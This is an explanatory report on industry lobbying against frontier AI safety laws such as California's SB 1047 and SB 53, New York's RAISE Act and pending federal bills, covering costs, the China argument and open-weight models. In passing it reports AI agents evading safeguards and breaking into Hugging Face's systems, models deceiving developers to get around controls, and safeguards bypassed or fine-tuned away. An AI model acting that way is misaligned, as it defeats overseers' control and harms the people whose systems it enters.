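# Industry opposition to laws on catastrophic and existential risk from AI

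## Which laws are at issue, and who opposes them?

Since 2022, governments in the United States and Europe have been writing laws to prevent disasters caused by the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Companies that build these systems, their investors and the associations that lobby for both have fought many of these laws. But some firms backed bills that others tried to defeat, and several changed position from one bill to the next.

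The laws apply to frontier models, meaning AI models among the most capable of their time. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer adjusts during training until the program predicts its training data well. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so most of the laws use a stand-in: the amount of computation that went into training. California and New York draw the line at 10^26 arithmetic operations, while the European Union presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25. Engineers estimate the figure with a rule of thumb:

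operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one), about two when the model processes the token and about four more when training adjusts the model. Training a model that uses a trillion parameters on each of 17 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 10^26 operations.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

Existential risk from AI is the risk that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI.

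Catastrophic risk covers smaller harms than existential risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define it as the risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The July 2026 text of a federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the office of Rep. Trahan, uses the same thresholds. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, set the damage threshold at $500 million. Extinction would mean more than eight billion deaths, over 160 million times the 50-death threshold.

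Many of the groups and researchers who campaign for these laws ("safety advocates" below) have the larger risk in mind. The Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement, co-sponsored SB 1047. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and many allied organizations wrote to the US Senate that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity." They requested fairly ordinary measures: binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff recalled hearing for years about an "existential threat to humankind." The bill he later introduced would create a licensing scheme.

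The gap between the motive and the text has practical reasons. Regulators need events that someone can verify, and courts need harms that someone can prove. Fines and lawsuits work by threatening a company with later penalties, which no one could impose after an extinction. The dangers also overlap. New York's definition covers a model that gives expert-level help with biological or nuclear weapons, one that commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and one that evades its developer's control. A model that can evade control on a small scale is the kind that makes people worry about a large-scale loss of control. And a legislator who finds talk of extinction far-fetched can still vote for a bill about power grids and pathogens.

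The state laws count only harm from a "single incident," as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 omitted those words, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act includes them. Under the "single incident" wording, if people gradually handed more and more decisions to AI systems and could not take them back, that would not count as a catastrophe at any point. A few proposals address existential risk directly. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit creating systems that exceed human abilities at most tasks or could destroy humanity.

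### The regulatory tools

A compute threshold determines which developers a law covers. It is useful because developers can calculate how much computation they will use before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But computation is only a rough measure of danger, and the relation between them shifts as training methods improve, so SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions from 2027. Lawmakers usually add a cost or revenue threshold to exclude small firms. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the main duties of SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

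The most common duty on the remaining developers is to publish a safety plan. Under SB 53, a large developer must publicly explain how it tests for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. It must then follow the plan and publish any change, with its reasons, within 30 days. New York requires the description to be "in detail," while California requires only the developer's "approach." In both states the company largely writes its own standard, and the state can punish it more easily for breaking a promise than for promising too little. The organizations behind the ARI letter objected to this arrangement.

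California allows 15 days for most incident reports to the government and New York allows 72 hours, with shorter deadlines in both states when people are in imminent danger. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Several types of incident count under the state laws only if someone is killed or injured. The federal draft of June 2026 did not require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so it would have covered more near misses. But it left out one type of incident that the state laws include, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

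In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a developer's safety practices match its description of them. SB 1047 would have required an audit every year, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would too. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the audit report would go to federal officials and participating state attorneys general, and the public would get a redacted copy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California has since enacted a framework for independent auditors, in September 2026, and that the White House has set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external auditors.

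Whistleblower laws protect employees who report dangers that neither auditors nor the public can see. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and often only employees know how those models behave. SB 53 bars retaliation against covered employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report inside the company.

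Liability rules make developers pay for harm. The final version of SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms and let the state's attorney general sue those who didn't. The RAISE Act is milder, with civil penalties but no right for injured people to sue under it. The draft federal SAFE AI Act goes furthest and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

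Developers have most reason to fear the power to block a release. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use, and would let the Commerce Secretary stop a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues single out another provision of the draft, which would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, require companies to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. In effect, the office could forbid fully automated AI research. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the draft's other provisions would take effect after 18 months.

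### The main measures

| Measure | Place | Date | Core duty | Status on December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose AI models | European Union | Adopted 2024 | Assess and reduce systemic risk from the most capable models | In force; model rules apply since August 2025 |
| SB 1047 | California | Introduced February 2024 | Take reasonable care against critical harms; yearly audit | Dead; governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
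| SB 53 | California | Signed September 2025 | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Signed December 2025 | Publish a detailed safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | Signed; due to take effect January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | 2026 | Safety duties for frontier developers | Passed by June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | US Congress | Introduced July 2026, since revised | Safety plans, outside evaluation, incident reports | Pending |
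| MONITOR Act | US Congress | Introduced December 2026 | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | Pending |
| SAFE AI Act | US Congress | Draft text December 2026 | Meet government-set standards under government testing | Discussion draft |

The federal bills are very new. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, about seven weeks after its discussion draft, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published its text on December 2, and Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a day later, in releases carried by Targeted News Service. The bills differ from earlier federal proposals on preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. In July, Obernolte's office presented a "uniform national standard" as one of the FRONTIER Act's merits in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce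 Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, but none of the three bills now under consideration would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling."

Enforcement can still change a law's effect after it passes. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

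Laws on bias, privacy, copyright and child safety differ from laws on catastrophic risk. They address harms that are already happening to identifiable people, who can bring evidence case by case. Many of them bind the deployer, the company that puts a model to use in a product or service, more than the developer that trained it. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, for example, dealt with decisions about jobs and housing, whatever the size of the model. The politics also differ. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws but exempted those on child safety, and OpenAI has funded a coalition that works on child-safety legislation in California. Counting industry opposition to all these laws together would make it hard to tell how much companies oppose any one kind.

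### The opponents and their interests

The large developers have the most at stake because the duties fall on them. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047 or raised concerns about it. Anthropic sought amendments, then judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic later spoke in favor of the RAISE Act.

Fines are a small part of what these companies could lose. The RAISE Act's maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, or 0.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. A delayed release costs far more when rivals ship new models every few months. Open-ended liability is even harder to price, and published safety plans can expose methods and weaknesses. Companies with these interests do not always oppose regulation. Schiff wrote in September 2026 that the biggest AI companies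 were "clamoring for regulation." But a company that wants a law may still want a weak one. Anthropic circulated its own federal bill that fall. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and saw it as a victory of business interests over safety concerns.

Investors and start-ups have a less direct stake. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young companies, both opposed SB 1047, although nearly all the companies they back fall far below its thresholds. Those companies could lose a supply of cheap models to build on. Many rely on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and a developer that faced liability for other people's modifications might stop giving its models away. Start-ups also had reason to doubt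 that the thresholds would stay where they were. SB 1047 applied to anyone who spent more than $10 million on further training of a covered model, and the federal draft of June 2026 set its lower revenue threshold at $50 million, a tenth of the threshold for a large developer in California and New York.

Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, sell the hardware that developers use for training. Requiring developers to write safety plans or report incidents costs chipmakers nothing, but a cap on training would cost them sales. The SAFE AI draft's limits on "inputs" could plausibly include computing power. Chipmakers therefore have more at stake as the proposals move from disclosure toward control of the pace of development.

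Trade groups lobby on behalf of member companies. TechNet, the Chamber of Progress, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce all opposed SB 1047. A company can let such a group take an unpopular position for it, but a member may also disagree with the group, so a trade group's letter is weak evidence of what any one member wants. Anthropic, for example, was a member of TechNet while TechNet fought SB 1047, a bill Anthropic came to favor.

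Academics and open-source organizations are not part of the industry, but they often opposed the same laws. Researchers at the University of California and Caltech wrote open letters against SB 1047, and the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng spoke against it. They feared the bill would harm research that depends on freely available models. Some opponents also had industry ties. Yann LeCun, one of the bill's best-known academic critics, was Meta's chief AI scientist, and the AI Alliance, which opposed the bill in the name of open development, was an initiative of Meta and IBM. Other academics and open-source advocates supported SB 1047, including Hinton, Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Lawrence Lessig, a co-founder of Creative Commons, who expected it to make open models safer and more popular with developers.

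## Would these laws slow innovation or help China?

In August 2024, days before the California Assembly voted on SB 1047, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and other trade groups sent Assembly members a list of objections. The list, *Floor Alert* (2024), contains most of the economic case against frontier AI laws. CalChamber argued that compliance costs, vague duties and liability for other people's misuse would discourage investment throughout the industry, including in small businesses that build on large models. It also argued that the bill would make the public less safe, because a weaker California would allow "other countries to dominate the future of AI" and American companies would struggle to build systems that could defend against dangerous models made elsewhere.

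In a letter to state senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047's author, OpenAI (2024) said the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers to leave California. It quoted a congresswoman's warning that companies might "simply not release models in California," and argued that federal rules would better preserve the American lead over China. After the veto, CalChamber repeated the case almost word for word in its *2025 Business Issues* (2025).

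These documents mix four claims: compliance is expensive, legal uncertainty deters investors, companies will leave, and delay helps China. Any of them could be true without the others. For instance, a company that moves from San Francisco to Austin reduces California's tax revenue but doesn't help China.

### The cost of compliance

As an invented but plausible example, suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run, and the finished model earns $20 million a month after running costs for a year, until its successor replaces it. The law requires the developer to have a safety plan, carry out testing and undergo a yearly audit.

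| Illustrative item | Cost | Share of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Five safety and legal staff at $400,000 each | $2 million | 2% |
| Testing | $1 million | 1% |
| Outside audit | $0.5 million | 0.5% |
| **Total for the year** | **$3.5 million** | **3.5%** |
| Three-month delay, successor still on schedule | $60 million | 60% |
| Three-month delay, whole schedule moves back | about $6 million | 6% |

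A delay changes the result, and how much depends largely on whether the law delays every developer or only some. If the model comes out three months late but its successor arrives on time, the model has a quarter less time to earn money, and the developer loses $60 million. If the successor and all the rivals' models are also three months late, the developer still earns its $240 million, but later, which costs it about $6 million at a 10 percent yearly cost of capital.

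A start-up below the threshold has no duties of its own. New York's law exempts companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The start-up might pay a lawyer $10,000 to confirm that it has no duties. It might also pay more for its supplier's model, but the developer in the example could recover its $3.5 million by raising prices less than 1.5 percent. A start-up that spends $1 million a year on model access would then pay less than $15,000 more per year.

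The exemption may not last. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) points out that a fixed threshold will in time cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. If the price of computation fell by 30 percent a year, the $100 million training run would cost about $17 million after five years. The $500 million revenue thresholds in California and New York partly guard against this.

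Published estimates of the real costs are rough, and the people who made them had policies to defend. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, opposed the RAISE Act. His *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) used several language models to estimate the hours of work the bill would require. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. An earlier AEI study, *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, used an average wage of $56.40 an hour for clerical staff, compliance officers and lawyers. At that wage the first year would cost $60,000 to $158,000, and at ten times that wage it would cost at most $1.6 million. Rinehart took the wide range as a sign that the law's burden was unpredictable. A language model's guess is poor evidence of what a company will spend, but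 even this opponent's method produced an estimate of roughly one full-time employee. The version of the bill he used also included regular outside audits, which the signed law does not require.

The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter European rules, estimated compliance costs from salaries, interviews and costs in other regulated industries. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumed five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco pay, an outside evaluation, and a system for documentation and quality control. The total was about €824,000 for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26, or 1.34 and 0.07 percent of the investment in each. These percentages somewhat understate the burden, because the investment includes chips, which a developer can reuse. The larger sum would be about 1.5 percent of the cost of the $100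 million run in the example. The estimate is for a 2023 European Parliament draft, which The Future Society chose as the most demanding text then under negotiation.

The much larger figures in circulation are for other laws. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats an estimate that the EU's AI Act could add up to 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. That estimate dates from 2021, before European lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce warns of up to 713,000 lost jobs nationally, a figure he extrapolates from Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

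A large developer can afford the staff and paperwork by either side's estimates. SB 53 should cost less than these estimates, since it doesn't require audits.

### Legal uncertainty and investment

Opponents of SB 1047 had a better argument about liability than about known costs, because a company can't easily budget for a lawsuit of unknown size. CalChamber compared the bill to holding an engine maker liable for any dangerous car that someone later builds around the engine. *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a report by the consultancy Encina Advisors posted on CalChamber's website, listed questions that Andreessen Horowitz had raised about the $100 million threshold, such as whether researchers' salaries and earlier training runs counted toward it. The report also cited an experiment in which a single automated method bypassed the safeguards of several leading models. If safeguards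 fail that easily, a developer might never be able to affirm that its model posed no unreasonable risk.

Wiener replied that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe followed a developer's failure to do its safety evaluation or reduce the risk, according to *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman 2024). But people friendly to regulation complained of vagueness too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called some of the RAISE Act's key definitions "overly broad/unclear," according to Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*.

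This complaint applies much less to SB 53. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 at one stage tied them to the cost of computing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It is still somewhat unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own safety plan, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), but a company can budget for a capped fine.

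Some critics object to any early law written for a specific technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that such laws lock in early designs and are hard to update, and that courts can handle new technology with general rules on injury, contract and fraud. This argument has some support from Ball, who notes that compute thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would have missed some of those models, although they were plainly at the frontier. But general injury law is also uncertain, because judges and juries decide after the harm whether a company took "reasonable care". CalChamber found that same phrase too vague in SB 1047.

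AI investment has not obviously slowed since SB 53 took effect. Encina's baseline was the $27.4 billion that investors put into all Bay Area AI start-ups in 2023. In February 2026, six weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic alone announced a $30 billion funding round. Investors might have put in more without the law, but nobody can observe that. These figures are also weak evidence of how SB 1047, which carried far more liability, would have affected investment.

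### Leaving California

Encina concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI industry would close or leave if SB 1047 passed. It did not estimate how many companies would go and conceded that the loss was hard to quantify. Most of its numbers describe what California already has rather than what it would lose under the bill. Its figure of 111,259 jobs, for example, covers private research across engineering and the physical and life sciences, of which AI is only a part. Encina also thought that other American states would be the most attractive destinations, which weakens the claim that relocation would help foreign rivals.

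In an *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, Jeffrey Quesnelle, founder of the start-up Nous Research, wrote that the company had begun to move its corporate offices out of California. He added that moving to another state was much easier than moving to another country.

But a developer can't escape these laws by moving. New York's law applies to frontier developers that make their models available in the state. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of his reply to OpenAI, Wiener said that SB 1047 likewise covered any company doing business in California. To avoid both states' laws, a developer would have to give up its customers there.

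Withholding products is therefore the more credible threat, and companies have done it elsewhere. In 2024 Meta kept a version of its Llama model out of the European Union, and Apple delayed AI features there. But those decisions arose from disputes over privacy and competition law, not catastrophic risk.

There is no well-documented case of a developer leaving California or withholding a model because of SB 53. Major releases and technical progress have continued. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the best score on a combined index of AI benchmarks has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. If SB 53 had slowed progress, that rate should have fallen in 2026. However, this is a weak test of stricter laws, because SB 53 never makes a developer wait for permission.

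OpenAI's position has also moved. In June 2026 it proposed writing SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law while overriding the states (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). OpenAI had always said it preferred federal rules, and these laws are milder than SB 1047, but the proposal suggests that it doesn't expect such duties to cripple it.

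### The lead over China

Andreessen Horowitz's campaign website claimed that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development," according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. For that to happen, the law would have to delay American developers enough to erase their lead.

America's lead over China is short enough for a delay to matter. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Delaying every American release by three months would use up over 40 percent of the average lead and three-quarters of the smallest.

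Estimates of how far China trailed the US in AI in 2026 vary. In the spring, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a widely watched ranking of text models, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reported a performance gap of about 3 percent, which doesn't translate into months. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could grow to nine months.

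Ahmed's reasons concerned export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers), not American safety laws. To the extent that Chinese developers do learn from American models' answers, a later American release would slow them down too.

The China argument is stronger against some laws than others. SB 53 requires a report when a model comes out, which a developer can write while it finishes testing. A law that requires government approval, such as the proposed MONITOR Act, could easily delay a release by three months if the agency were slow or short of staff. Even then, the developer could normally keep using the model internally to build the next one, so the country's technical lead would shrink by less than the delay in sales. A law that also restricted internal use, as the SAFE AI draft might, would slow that work too. Many competitors could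 take advantage of an American pause. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) counts three leading American developers against dozens of strong Chinese ones.

CalChamber warned that other countries "may not play by the same rules," but China's rules are stricter than California's at the stage before release. Since August 2023, companies there have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the public. This review can delay a release, but it has little to do with preventing a catastrophe, because reviewers look mainly for forbidden political content. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. China's national framework for AI safety has listed loss of human control as a risk since its first version in September 2024, but compliance is voluntary.

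### Existing safety work and the cost of a disaster

Supporters of these laws reply that large developers already do most of what the laws require. Wiener said this about SB 1047, and the staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called its requirements "not onerous." Under SB 53, developers that already publish the required information in "system cards," the reports that accompany new models, meet the law's disclosure requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, judged the draft EU code's heaviest requirements mostly feasible for big companies.

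If that is right, the developer in the worked example already pays for its staff and tests, and the law adds little cost beyond the $500,000 audit. An opponent can fairly ask what such a law would achieve. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2024 that most companies were testing their models to comply with President Biden's executive order, which a later president could rescind, and that SB 1047 would make the duty permanent. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

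Supporters also argue that a disaster could set the industry back further than any of these laws. A smaller incident has already brought demands for slower development. In 2026, after reports that OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies to agree to pace development until safety research caught up (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). None of the three laws requires this.

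How much delay this argument can justify depends on how much a law would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would shut the industry down for two years, and a law cut the annual chance of one by one percentage point, the law would prevent an expected loss of 0.24 months of business a year, or about a week. For the developer in the example, that week is worth $4.8 million, which is more than the $3.5 million cost of compliance but far less than the $60 million that a three-month delay could cost. A developer considering only its own revenue would accept the paperwork and oppose the delay, but a legislator would also have to consider the deaths a catastrophe would cause.

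## Would they end the open release of AI models?

The developer in the last worked example sold access to its model, so it could fix a problem after release. Developers that publish their models' weights (the trained parameters) give up that ability. Opponents of SB 1047 therefore argued that a duty to control a model after release would amount to a ban on open release. Many academics with no stake in the developers' profits agreed.

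### What a developer gives up

A closed model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, so the developer can block suspicious requests, close accounts, update the model or turn it off. An open-weight model is a set of files that users can run on their own hardware without contacting the developer. In May 2024, about a month after Meta released Llama 3, the AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* reported more than a million downloads and over 600 modified versions. Even if Meta had taken down its own files, it could not have recalled those copies.

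Users can also remove the safeguards. A filter that screens requests is separate software, so a user can leave it out. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from its weights, but fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can undo it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reported that the safeguards could be removed from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A built-in off switch wouldn't help, because a user could delete the code that let the developer stop the program.

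A developer can easily obey a law that requires it to shut down a closed model, but it cannot shut down copies of an open one. Developers of both kinds can meet a duty to prevent misuse, but the open developer must do all the work before release and assume that someone will strip out the safeguards. Opponents call this discrimination against openness. Supporters can reply that the extra burden matches an extra danger, since nobody can take back an open release that turns out to be a mistake.

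### The case for openness

Researchers can't do some experiments through a chat window. To find out how a model stores a fact, or whether retraining removes a dangerous skill, they have to read and change its weights. Joseph Gonzalez, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, wrote alongside the *Open Letter* against SB 1047 that open-source models were essential for AI research, "including work on AI safety." The first three of the letter's 228 signatories were Berkeley professors. Partners at Andreessen Horowitz and employees of Meta and Nvidia also signed. LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, with no mention of his job at Meta.

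Open models also give small companies an alternative to a few large suppliers. A developer can raise the price of a closed model or withdraw it, but a start-up that has downloaded an open model can keep using it. One signatory, who ran a health-care start-up, wrote that his company could not do its work without open-source AI. In a later statement supporting a veto, the AI Alliance warned that SB 1047 would increase "reliance on proprietary systems."

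The alliance also argued that openness improves security, as it has for ordinary software, because outsiders can find flaws. This is only partly true of AI models. Programmers can read source code and fix the faulty line, whereas nobody can yet interpret most of what a model's weights do. Outsiders can still test an open model more thoroughly than a closed one, but a corrected version doesn't replace the copies people already have.

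Andrew Ng objected to regulating models at all. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng (2024) wrote that SB 1047 made the mistake of regulating "technology rather than applications" and that open source had come close to "taking a major blow." LeCun likewise argued that liability for other people's misuse would stop companies from distributing open models. Rules on applications work well for a hospital or a bank, which a regulator can inspect, but less well against someone planning a biological attack, who will ignore them.

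SB 1047 would not have applied to the open models that existed when the legislature debated it. The AI Alliance acknowledged in May 2024 that no openly available model had reached 10^26 operations. The bill threatened future models that only a few companies could afford to train and that universities and start-ups can't build themselves.

### Fei-Fei Li and the "kill switch"

The best-known version of the open-weight argument came from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. On August 6, 2024, she wrote that California's AI bill was well-intended but would harm the American AI ecosystem (Li, 2024). She said the bill required every large model to have a "kill switch," and argued that programmers would be much more hesitant to write code and collaborate if they feared that the models they built on would be deleted. She also argued that students would lose access to the models they learn from. Li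 had a business interest as well as an academic one, since her start-up World Labs had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that, as he understood the latest version, the shutdown duty did not apply to open models outside the original developer's control (Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*). Whether he was right depends on the wording, which legislators changed several times.

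In April 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies on computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person," without specifying which person. The bill's June 5 version named the original developer and companies that operate large computing clusters. It also excluded models obtained under a standard license without negotiation, as most open releases are. CalChamber complained that the exclusions were "unnecessarily difficult to interpret."

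Legislators then simplified the definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on June 18, said the open-source community "can rest easy." But the new definition covered both "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer." An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so a downloaded copy seemed to be exempt under the second phrase because the developer no longer controlled it. It was also still a covered model, however, and the first phrase was not limited to models the developer controlled.

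This was the wording when Li's article appeared. Her reading was possible, although the committee had intended the opposite. Brookings called the question of whether she had misrepresented the bill "more ambiguous" than other disputes about it. Her fear that people's downloaded models would be deleted was less reasonable, because no developer can delete them. Later that month, legislators added "controlled by a developer" to the first phrase as well. From then on, the objection was wrong about what developers had to do.

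The final text kept a different shutdown duty, which required companies that rented out very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines on which a major customer trained or ran models. In a letter published on August 23 by a trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), a coalition still complained of a "kill switch" and warned that customers would leave American cloud providers. A cloud company could have shut down a downloaded model running on its rented machines, but not one running on a user's own.

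### Who answers for a modified model?

Responsibility for modified models was a harder problem than the shutdown duty, which got the attention. Suppose a developer spends $120 million to train an open-weight model, and two groups fine-tune copies of it, one for $2 million and the other for $15 million. If $1 million buys 10^24 operations, the original model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the smaller modification 2 × 10^24 and the larger one 1.5 × 10^25.

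| Version of SB 1047 | When the modifier takes over responsibility | $2 million copy | $15 million copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 8, 2024 | Never | Original developer | Original developer |
| June 5 | Above 25% of the original computation ($30 million here) | Original developer | Original developer |
| June 20 | From 3 × 10^25 operations ($30 million here) | Original developer | Original developer |
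| Final text, August | From 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost more than $10 million | Probably original developer | Original developer |

The text that the California Legislature passed made a modifier responsible only if the fine-tuning cost over $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. People often mentioned only the cost threshold, so the $15 million result may be surprising. If the price of computing fell by more than half, $15 million would buy enough operations to make the modifier the responsible developer.

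The $10 million minimum kept small modifiers from becoming developers under the bill as computing prices fell. Without it, anyone who used 3 × 10^25 operations would have become one, however little they paid. That much computation costs $30 million in the example, but it would cost $10 million after about three years at the 30 percent yearly price decline assumed earlier. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from a co-sponsor of the bill, the minimum was permanent and no agency could change it.

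The "probably" in the table reflects an apparent drafting error in the final definition of a derivative. Read literally, the definition includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so the $2 million copy would be neither a derivative nor a new covered model. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes any modified version as a derivative. Under either reading, the original developer had to test for the risks of later modification and could be liable for harm that its release had "materially enabled."

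The bill required only reasonable care and penalized lapses only if they caused harm or an imminent threat, so developers would not have to pay for every misuse. For the $120 million model, the maximum penalty was $12 million for a first violation and $36 million for a later one, plus damages with no stated limit. The developer was not liable if an attacker could have done the same harm without the model. The attacker remained liable under other laws.

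Open developers could not have used a license to make modifiers responsible in their place, because the final text voided any contract that shifted liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to a model. The spending threshold mainly helped people who modified models, although Wiener cited it as an answer to open-source concerns, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The company that released the original model would still have had to consider every modification that cost less than the threshold.

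The committee's analysis expressed doubt that this was possible. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's own guidance indicated that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 could begin to change a model's behavior. That is one token for every 65 million in the original training. A developer can't test every modification that uses between that amount of training and a quarter of the original computation.

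The bill's supporters replied in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could still open-source any covered model if it ran safety tests and reached a reasonable judgment about the results. This is a good answer for models without dangerous capabilities. But if a model could help build a biological weapon once someone removed its safeguards, a jury might well find that releasing the weights was unreasonable. Brookings accepted that the bill made open release harder in such cases, but noted that ordinary negligence law might do the same. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, thought the amendments had reduced the harm to open source but left a significant burden.

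SB 1047 would not have ended open release in general, but it could have stopped the release of the most dangerous open models, which was part of its purpose.

### Open models under the laws that passed

SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no general exemption for open models, but neither requires a developer to be able to shut down released copies or makes it liable for harm done with someone else's modified version. Open developers above the thresholds must still publish and follow a safety plan. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they secure "unreleased" weights, which leaves them free to release others. The AI Alliance opposed the RAISE Act for "placing liability on developers for downstream uses they cannot control," but the signed law penalizes developers for breaking their own planning and reporting duties.

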